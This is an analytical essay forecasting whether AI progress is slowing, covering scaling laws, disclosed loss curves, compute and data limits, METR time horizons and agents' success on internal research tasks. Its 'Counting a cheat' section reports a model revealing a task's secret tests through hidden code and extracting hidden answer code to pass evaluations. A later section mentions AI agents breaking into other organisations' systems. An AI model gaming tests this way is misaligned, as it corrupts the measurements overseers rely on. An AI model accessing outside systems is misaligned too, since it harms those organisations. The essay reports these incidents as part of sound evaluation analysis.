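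The formula is less reliable for estimating how much improvement is left. Most of the runs behind it were far smaller than any model in the table, and the estimate of *E* has a standard error of 0.03, almost as large as the whole gain from the second increase. Another formula may extrapolate better. *Skaling* (2026) fitted a modified law to a restricted set of runs and reduced the error on distant extrapolations from 9.8 to 1.6, but the error barely changed with the full set.

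Smaller reductions in loss do not necessarily mean smaller gains in ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Once a model has learned grammar and common phrases, it can improve mainly on the hard tokens, such as the next step of an argument, and these may matter most to a user. Small improvements also add up over a long task. If a model's error rate per step is proportional to its removable loss, each tenfold increase in computing power would cut the error rate by a third. By the formula for compounding errors, the model could then complete tasks about 1.5 times as long. A second tenfold increase would lengthen tasks by the same factor, even though it would reduce loss by less than the first.

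Nobody has shown that error rates follow loss in this way. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a bolder claim, according to Mint's *Explained*. He says that as models approach the floor, loss will fall more slowly, but smaller reductions will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. He also says that nobody knows where the floor is, which makes the claim hard to test.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

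Laboratories usually keep their models' loss secret, so outsiders had little evidence when they argued about whether pretraining had stalled. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training data.

The measure is log-perplexity, another name for loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The average of these values over all tokens is the log-perplexity. GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. A later model with a score of about 0.76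 typically gave it 47%. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, that later model began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another.

OpenAI's record partly supports the people who said in late 2024 that pretraining had stalled. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the base models hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the data and finds that improvement then became seven times as fast, with loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

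Pachocki expects further new abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. Getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the new rate and roughly three years at the old one, so it matters a lot whether the acceleration is real. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small. OpenAI may also have changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o without correcting for the change, which would distort the flat part of the curve more than the recent fall. The test uses only code, so a model could do better on it simply because OpenAI had put more code into its training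 data.

The record doesn't test the scaling law either. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power in place of dates. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the flat years reflect worse returns or just small increases in pretraining.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own loss curve. That curve also falls over time, but the two companies test on different data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely. As evidence, he compares OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures in the table are from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site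 IT之家.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

People who think RL now matters more than pretraining often compare GPT-4o with o3. The models differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points in measured ability, which supports their view. But o3 also reasons at length before it answers, so the 22 points combine the effects of RL and test-time compute. The table also contains evidence in favour of pretraining. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores ten points higher, and neither model reasons at length before it answers.

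### Whether the newer methods will run out

RL may have produced a one-time boost because it started as such a small share of training. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million and RL costs $1 million. Increasing RL tenfold raises the total from $101 million to $110 million, and increasing it 100-fold raises the total to $200 million. The next tenfold increase raises it to $1.1 billion. A developer can therefore scale up RL quickly for a year or two, but after that RL can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* thought this rapid scale-up could explain the faster growth in METR's time horizons. If the scale-up then stopped, the boost would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

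Ord also thinks that RL uses compute inefficiently. When he compared the charts OpenAI published with o1, he found that RL training needed about twice as many tenfold increases in compute as test-time scaling did to produce the same rise in score. If a given rise took 100 times the test-time compute, it would take 10,000 times the RL training compute. But a company pays for test-time compute every time somebody uses the model. Ord argues that much of the recent progress came from spending more on test-time compute, and that the hourly cost of some models is now close to a person's.

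Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees. A reader proposed checking whether the cost of running the models doubles faster than the time horizon does. If a task twice as long costs twice as much, AI's cost per hour of work stays the same, but if it costs four times as much, the hourly cost doubles with every doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the hourly cost would end up nearly 50 times as high after the 5.6 doublings it takes to go from week-long to year-long tasks.

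Even that might only delay AGI's use. If the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold every year, a system that costs 100 times as much as a human worker will cost five times as much, the Forecasting Research Institute's limit, in about 16 months. AGI could therefore exist in 2028 but not meet the institute's definition until 2029 or 2030.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers began using models that write out their reasoning, more RL and more test-time compute within the same few months, which is also when measured progress accelerated. Epoch's data therefore don't show how much each method contributed. One of Epoch's four measures, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their RL at such conditions. If so, the gains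 from RL transfer less widely than most benchmarks indicate.

If RL was the main cause of growth in time horizons and has finished catching up, that growth should have slowed by now. METR's November estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months shows no slowdown. But OpenAI's base models began to improve faster in 2026, which could have hidden a fall in the returns to RL.

### How much text is left

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, and each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies that by 3.2. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of public human text, adjusted for quality and repetition, was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032. At the same ratio, a run that used all of it would need nearly 300 times as much computing power as the 10²⁶ run. If computing power keeps growing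 tenfold every two years, that is about five years away. Many developers will need the text sooner, because they train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

The Stanford AI100 panel, Constantin reports, thinks new high-quality data is already running short. The scaling law gives some reason not to treat this as a wall. At 300 trillion tokens, the data term is only about 0.01, so even unlimited extra text of the same kind would reduce loss very little. A developer who runs out of text can still train a larger model. (This assumes that the formula holds hundreds of times beyond the data behind it, and 0.01 is smaller than the uncertainty about the floor.)

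Developers can also have a model write new training text, called synthetic data. This works best on tasks whose answers can be checked. For example, a model can attempt a million programming problems, and the developer can keep the solutions that pass their tests. History and business strategy have no such filter, so the model may only repeat its existing mistakes. A shortage of human text therefore strengthens the argument that AI will improve faster at mathematics and coding than at other work.

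### Chips, power and money

Developers have increased the computing power they use for training roughly tenfold every two years. At that rate, the largest runs should now be far bigger than GPT-4's, but IT之家 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, many of them far fewer. Most of Anthropic's recent progress must therefore have come from better methods, including those its own AI helped to develop. Training may also have more room to grow than the size of today's models suggests, because a company with enough chips could still run a much larger training job than the ones behind many current products.

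That room is limited. The commenter quoted earlier expected the rapid growth to last until 2026, when companies would finish the first campuses that draw one gigawatt of power, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. The table starts from one such campus and continues the tenfold growth. Its round-number assumptions, chosen for illustration, are that chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year and that a gigawatt of data centre costs $50 billion.

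| Year | Computing power | Electricity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 1 gigawatt | $50 billion |
| 2028 | 10 | 5 gigawatts | $255 billion |
| 2030 | 100 | 26 gigawatts | $1.3 trillion |
| 2032 | 1,000 | 133 gigawatts | $6.6 trillion |

The figures in the 2028 row look possible for a very rich company. By 2030, a single developer would need more than a trillion dollars, and by 2032 it would need about a quarter of the electricity the United States now uses on average. Cheaper chips would delay these dates by a year or two, but no plausible saving would offset tenfold growth for long.

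Investors may stop funding AI before the electricity runs out. The AI100 panel found that spending on data centres and chips had already passed that of earlier booms and was straining supplies of energy and fresh water, while the returns had yet to appear. Voters can also reject AI data centres, as Constantin reports they did in 40 of 41 US ballot measures in November 2026. More money can't always buy parts quickly either, because three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a new memory factory takes years to build.

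### Why 2028 to 2030 could be a turning point

Several forecasters, including Benjamin Todd in his 2025 article, conclude from these limits that tenfold increases in the computing power used for AI can't continue at their current rate much past 2030. If such increases are what bring AGI closer, they argue, the chance of its arrival in any one year is highest while that rate lasts.

The next table shows how this affects a forecast. One forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. The other uses the same figure through 2030, then lowers it to 6% in 2031 and 3% from 2032 because they expect inputs to have stopped multiplying by then.

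| Year | Yearly chance if inputs slow | Total chance by the end of the year, inputs slow | Total chance by the end of the year, steady 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| 2029 | 10% | 27% | 27% |
| 2030 | 10% | 34% | 34% |
| 2031 | 6% | 38% | 41% |
| 2032 | 3% | 40% | 47% |
| 2033 | 3% | 42% | 52% |
| 2038 | 3% | 50% | 72% |

The slowdown moves the median from 2033 to 2038 without changing the chance of AGI by 2030. It also means that if 2030 ended without AGI, the second forecaster's median would jump from 2038 to 2052, even though the forecast had allowed for that outcome. Eli Lifland's August forecast for the automated coder was similarly lopsided, with a long tail to 2070.

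The weak point is the assumption that the yearly chance of AGI depends on how fast computing power is growing, when it may depend partly on how much there is. If AGI requires a new method, such as a way for models to learn on the job, researchers will have at least as many chips for experiments in 2032 as in any earlier year, even if the total has stopped rising. The yearly chance would then level off after 2030 instead of falling to 3%. A sharp fall makes most sense to people who think that present methods will produce AGI if developers scale them up enough.

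### Pauses in training

Companies can also choose to pause some of their training, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026 after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. One of OpenAI's pauses, in August, stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, about an eighth of the time METR's time horizons now take to double. A pause that short barely affects the forecast dates, and it isn't evidence of a plateau, because the methods still work when training resumes.

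A longer pause could matter more. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and not to train past each limit until they can monitor their models well enough. He has not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable, and could push developers towards more RL. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, outside auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

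A pause in the largest training runs would also delay AGI by less than the length of the pause if chip factories kept working through it. After a year's pause, a company would have more computing power than before and could make up some of the lost time with a bigger run.

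## Whether measured progress has slowed

If computing power, data or money were already running short, improvement in test results should eventually slow. Two long-running series of those results, METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index, have grown faster since 2024 than before, and neither shows a clear slowdown. But METR's estimates are now too uncertain to rule out a slowdown that began in mid-2026.

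### From test runs to a time horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, it hires people with about five years' relevant experience and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that one person finishes in an hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. Gary Marcus describes one of the longer tasks, which is to write software that matches payments across time zones and currencies. The instructions run to 3,000 words, and experts take an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

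METR ignores failed human attempts when it estimates how long tasks take, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the models' horizons rose by 28–47%. Witkin objects that METR's sample of testers was very small and biased. Either problem could make every horizon too long or too short, but it would distort the trend only if it affected long tasks differently from short ones.

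After each model's six attempts at every task, METR's staff review suspicious runs for cheating and fit a logistic curve to the results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*)

*H* is the 50% horizon, because *P* is one half when *t* equals *H*. The constant *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To find the 80% horizon, set *P* to 0.8, which gives

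*t* = *H* / 4^(1/*k*)

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where the 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% ones. That corresponds to a *k* of about 0.86. With this *k*, a model whose 50% horizon is ten hours would succeed on 88% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 12% of 100-hour tasks.

Because *k* varies between models, the two horizons can grow at different rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model set a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, but that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. Anyone looking only at the 80% horizon would have thought progress had stalled.

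*How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic curve makes steady doubling almost inevitable, since a new model that solves one more task will appear to continue the trend. This is partly right, because METR has few very long tasks and solving one more of them can lengthen the horizon a lot. But METR fits the curve to each model separately, so a model that solved only what its predecessor had solved would get the same horizon. The post also points out that developers are trying to improve on this kind of task. This objection is harder to answer, because automatically scored tasks like METR's are well suited to reinforcement learning. Horizons may therefore be growing faster than ability on work that developers don't train for.

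### How much the trend depends on the tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced its original tasks with a larger set called Time Horizon 1.1. It also moved its tests to different software, which made little difference. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
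| GPT-4 (March 2023 version), 50% horizon | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5, 50% horizon | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% horizon | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h) |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, even though most of the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals about a month of progress at the recent rate.

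A bigger problem is the shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR relied on estimated times for 26 of those. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. METR's confidence interval ran from five to 66 hours. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that a difference of one task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

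Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for a month to do it. METR still added much longer tasks in its 20 November update, along with some open-ended ones that need more judgement. Newsroom America reports that the times for the added tasks are estimates.

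Errors in those estimates could distort the trend. For example, if METR's times were right for one-hour tasks but twice the true value for week-long (40-hour) ones, a measured rise from one hour to 40 would really be a rise from one hour to 20. The measured rise is 5.3 doublings, which takes 19 months at 3.6 months each. The real rise would be 4.3 doublings over the same 19 months, so the true doubling time would be 4.4 months.

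The November estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is slower than January's estimate of 89 days for the period since 2024 but faster than its estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. Because METR had changed its tasks again, neither comparison shows whether progress sped up or slowed down. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the update's title.

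The two most recent records don't settle the question either. Claude Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September. If Mythos's true horizon was 16 hours, horizons doubled about every four months between the two records, which is nearly the usual rate. If it was 30 hours, which METR's old tasks couldn't rule out, the doubling time was about a year, which would be a sharp slowdown.

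Still, the September result came earlier than the older trend implied. In April, Lee calculated that if horizons doubled every six or seven months, models would reach week-long tasks in 2027.

### Counting a cheat

Models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup, and warned that the time horizon it measured depended heavily on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated.

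To see why, suppose a model attempts many ten-hour tasks, solving 40% honestly, cheating on 30% and failing the other 30%. With the *k* of 0.86 from above, its 50% horizon depends on the scoring rule as follows.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 40% | About 6 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 57% | About 14 hours |
| Count it as success | 70% | About 27 hours |

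The highest horizon is more than four times the lowest, a difference equal to over seven months of progress at the recent rate. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly, though it seems the natural choice. Leaving out runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, but it may have cheated because it was stuck. METR adds that the wording of its instructions can affect how often models cheat. If cheating becomes more common, the trend will depend more on the scoring rule.

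### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index doesn't depend on any single set of tasks. It gives each model an ability score *C*, and gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Epoch chooses the values that best fit all the published results. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both of their tests. A test that has become too easy has little effect on the ranking of good models, because every good model scores nearly 100% when *C* is far above *D*.

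Epoch estimates that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. It later estimated 14 points a year for the period since the end of 2024. OpenAI puts the rate since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year on its own version of the index, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The difference is small, and the periods and versions of the index differ, so the figures suggest steady growth rather than a new acceleration.

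Time horizons seem to show much the same trend. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, and at 16.4 points every 3.7 months. The comparison is a useful check, but the two measures aren't independent because both rely heavily on tasks that a program can score. An index built from benchmarks has whatever bias those benchmarks share. METR acknowledged the same problem with the index in its Anthropic study, saying that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

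An overall score can also hide differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's mathematics score of 170 is a record, but it scores 164 in software engineering to Fable's 167, so someone who only writes software could have switched from Fable to Astra and seen no improvement.

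In 2025 METR looked for such differences in more fields. Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming doubled every two to six months. On tasks where a model has to use a computer by looking at its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only once every 20 months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Testing mainly software and mathematics therefore makes AI look much more capable than it is elsewhere, though driving is the only one of these fields where it would also greatly exaggerate the speed of progress. The results are more than a year old and cover only a few kinds of work.

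### Tests that models outgrow

Progress on a single benchmark often appears to plateau, sometimes because of the test itself. MMLU, published in 2020, covers subjects from history to computer science. GPT-3 scored 43.9% that year and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, a gain of about 14 points a year. GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Timothy B. Lee notes that companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU results.

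In early 2025, the best model scored 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder replacement for MMLU. By April 2026, the best score had risen to 44.7%, although MMLU scores had stopped rising. MMLU scores therefore stopped rising because of the test's limits, while newer models were still getting better at answering difficult questions.

A succession of new tests can also make progress look steadier than it is. People who write a hard benchmark choose questions that current models get wrong, so scores start low and have plenty of room to rise even when overall progress is slowing. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored only 12% on a new test of professional fields such as chip design, law and finance. A low first score shows that the test is hard, but only results from later models will show how fast AI is improving at it.

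Scores on the same test may not be comparable either. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored nearly 12 points higher on ARC just by using more computing power. Measuring progress on a fixed test requires keeping the questions, tools and computing power the same, because otherwise part of the gain may come from the new conditions.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't open to most of these objections, because nobody could have trained a model on the answer. Mowshowitz first called it a "claimed" proof in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but by Thanksgiving was writing without qualification that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the hypothesis.

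The independent verification Williams reports was possible so soon because Lean checks each step. People still need to confirm that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, and that the checking software works, but they can do this without reading the whole proof. Claude's shortened version will matter more to mathematicians who want to understand why the hypothesis is true.

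More proofs followed, including some from Google. Proofs that have not been formalized are less certain until specialists have read them, which can take months for a long argument, so fewer results may be confirmed than were announced.

These results show that AI's mathematical ability did not level off in early 2026, and they are consistent with Astra's high score in mathematics. They don't show how fast AI is improving, because famous problems have no common scale of difficulty and a count of successes means little without the number of failed attempts. The results also come from the field where plateau theorists most expect AI to keep improving.

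### The cost behind a straight line

METR's chart plots time horizons against release dates, so the trend could look steady even if costs were rising rapidly. Rising costs would fit Toby Ord's argument that much of the recent progress came from spending more on test-time compute.

Spending on agents inside OpenAI is rising. The median researcher there used about $2,400 worth a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest-spending tenth used around $23,000, according to iXBT, which values the usage at OpenAI's public prices. But researchers were also running far more agents, and the daily amount of agent work per researcher had risen from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days. If that figure and the median bill describe the same typical researcher, an agent cost about $53 an hour, close to the minimum METR pays a human tester. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than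 people on the tasks they complete, so a successful agent would do an hour of human work for less than $53. Failed attempts would raise the cost.

These figures don't suggest that cost has cancelled out the gains so far. To test the objection properly, METR or someone else would have to publish time horizons measured with a fixed budget for each task. If those stopped growing while the usual horizons kept doubling, the sceptics would be right that much of the progress came from spending more on each task.

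### What a plateau would look like

The signs of a plateau differ from one measure to another.

| Measure | Sign of a plateau | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | Several new models in a row fall below the old trend on the same tasks | Doubling about every 3.6 months, but recent changes are unclear |
| METR's 80% horizon | As above, or a growing gap between the 50% and 80% horizons | A possible slowdown, based on a forecast |
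| Epoch Capabilities Index | The best score rises by well under 14 points a year | No sign of one |
| A single benchmark | Scores stop rising well below the highest possible score | Flat on MMLU, but only near its maximum |
| Mathematical results | Sustained attempts at new problems produce few proofs | No sign of one, though failures are hard to count |

The 80% horizon comes closest to showing a slowdown. If Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 is right, the horizon will have doubled only once in eight months, after rising sevenfold in the previous eight. But the rule of thumb based on Epoch's index implies nearly two doublings over the same period as Todd's forecast. METR's measurements of the 80% horizon would be better evidence than either estimate.

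After the January update, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027 as the rapid increase in reinforcement learning ended. A doubling every 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year. METR doesn't try to forecast a slowdown by fitting a curve that levels off, because tiny differences in the early data would imply very different ceilings.

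A real slowdown could also take a long time to detect. If the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 to 7 months right after GPT-6 Astra, the best model six months later would have a horizon of about 72 hours instead of 127. That is less than a twofold difference, whereas the top of Opus 4.6's confidence interval was 13 times the bottom. After a year, the horizons would be about 130 and 400 hours, still too close to tell apart if METR's estimates were that uncertain. Results from several models would reduce that uncertainty. Epoch's index might reveal a slowdown sooner, because halving its growth rate would leave the best model seven points below the trend after a year, more than three times the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1.

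## Whether test results carry over to ordinary work

Time horizons and index scores come mostly from tasks that a computer can mark, but most jobs are messier. Lee points out that at work, one task often depends on another, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues can disagree about whether the result is any good. METR's tasks also rarely require a model to economise on a limited resource, which Witkin lists among the differences METR has acknowledged. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the time-horizon method, METR wrote that models couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant, and that it was unclear how their rapid gains corresponded to real-world impact.

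Outsiders had little data on that question until September 2026, when OpenAI began publishing how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. Google then released a similar chart. At both companies, the agents do much worse than one would expect from their benchmark scores. These figures matter more than most workplace data because the case for AGI by 2028 relies on AI being good at AI research, which is the work OpenAI measured.

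### OpenAI's record of its own tasks

OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates also vary a lot with the kind of work. The next table combines figures from OpenAI's introduction with others from iXBT and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows probably overlap, since communication, analysis and infrastructure are broader categories than the rest.

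| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models | 25% |

Surprisingly, agents fail at three-quarters of the coding tasks in the table's last row, even though code is easy to test and models get some of their best benchmark results in software. Those tasks may be longer than the others. Agents may also struggle to fit new code into a large private system that they never saw in training. If so, being quick to check is only part of what makes a task easy for AI.

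OpenAI described its method in September. The method sorts tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and uses an AI classifier to look for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. This probably makes the agents look better than they are, because the outcome is most often uncertain when the work needs judgement.

The September figures also included successes in which a person had helped. Over the preceding six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures include only tasks that agents finished on their own. This explains how OpenAI could announce an "automated research intern" in September and then report in November that agents finish only 35% of tasks lasting most of a day. The intern can do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days,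 but it works under human direction.

OpenAI itself warns that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Between January and August, researchers used agents notably more for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table. If agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 43% of infrastructure tasks, and those are the only tasks delegated, then raising monitoring's share from a fifth to two-fifths lifts the overall success rate from 50% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

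Only a very large shift in the mix of tasks could double a success rate, so much of the improvement is surely real. Changes in the mix can also hide improvement. OpenAI says researchers increasingly give agents higher-level and longer tasks. If these are harder than other tasks of the same length, the published success rates understate how much the agents have improved.

### Naam's gap

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, converts the two companies' figures into 80% time horizons and gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that the horizons estimated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. He also says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. Google's chart covers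 only one period, so it can't show growth, and Anthropic hasn't released comparable data.

Naam's figure of 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's own data would give, because he raised the success rates to allow for cases where researchers asked for something ambiguous or impossible, or where the agent's tools broke. He says the uncertainty in that adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

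A rough calculation shows how much impossible requests could affect the horizon. Two points are enough to fit METR's curve, and OpenAI published rates for two bands of task length. We treat the tasks in the two bands as taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively, the geometric midpoint of each band. The table shows the horizons calculated first from the published rates and then by assuming that a tenth of the requests were impossible.

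| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, published rates | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, published rates | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, a tenth impossible | 1 hour | 3 hours | 4.4 months |
| 80% horizon, a tenth impossible | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |

The 50% horizon barely depends on the assumption about impossible requests, and it has grown almost as fast as METR's. The 80% horizon depends on that assumption much more. If a fifth of all requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could succeed at no more than 80% of them, and its 80% horizon would be close to zero. A high success rate therefore depends on the quality of the requests as well as the agent's ability.

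The 80% figures in the table are also fragile because they come from extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If October's rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the published rates would give an 80% horizon of 24 minutes instead of 16, so a slightly worse agent would appear to have a much longer horizon. The match between the table's 16 minutes and Naam's is therefore partly luck, and his claim that the gap is growing looks weaker than his claim that a gap exists.

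The size of the gap also depends on which figures are compared. The 33-fold gap is between OpenAI's 16 minutes and a horizon of nearly nine hours, which is estimated from index scores. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the early Claude Mythos, an older model, or about 12 times OpenAI's figure. At 50% success, GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours on METR's tasks is about 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table.

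METR had expected a gap, because the people it times are slower than experts in the field. Naam says METR estimates that difference at up to tenfold. He also credits *AI 2027* with saying that benchmark times and real ones might differ significantly.

If OpenAI's estimates of human time assume one of its own experienced researchers, a tenfold difference would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold and the 18-fold gap to about twofold. The remaining gaps are not much larger than the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler thinks the human times alone could cause.

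So METR's measurements and OpenAI's can both be roughly right, but that doesn't make the forecasts right. An employer who wants to replace a year of an employee's work cares about what that employee would do in a year, and a newcomer would need far longer to do the same. The internal figures are the better starting point for that purpose.

### What the gap does to dates

A gap that stays the same size delays AGI less than its size suggests. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's recent rate of one every 3.6 months. The following table uses that rate, and the older rate of one doubling about every seven months, to project from the internal horizons when agents would reach tasks of one working year.

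| Starting point, autumn 2026 | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 50% horizon of 2.2 hours | 9.8 | September 2029 | Summer 2032 |
| OpenAI, 80% horizon of 16 minutes | 12.9 | August 2030 | Spring 2034 |
| Google, 80% horizon of 9 minutes | 13.7 | November 2030 | Autumn 2034 |

None of these dates falls in 2028, and they still assume that horizons on real work grow at METR's rates. At the five-month doubling time from OpenAI's published rates, the 50% horizon would reach a working year in late 2030. The 80% horizon would reach it around 2047 if it kept doubling every 19 months. Assuming that a tenth of requests are impossible brings that date forward to about 2036, and this 11-year shift from one assumption is a good reason not to rely on the 80% projection.

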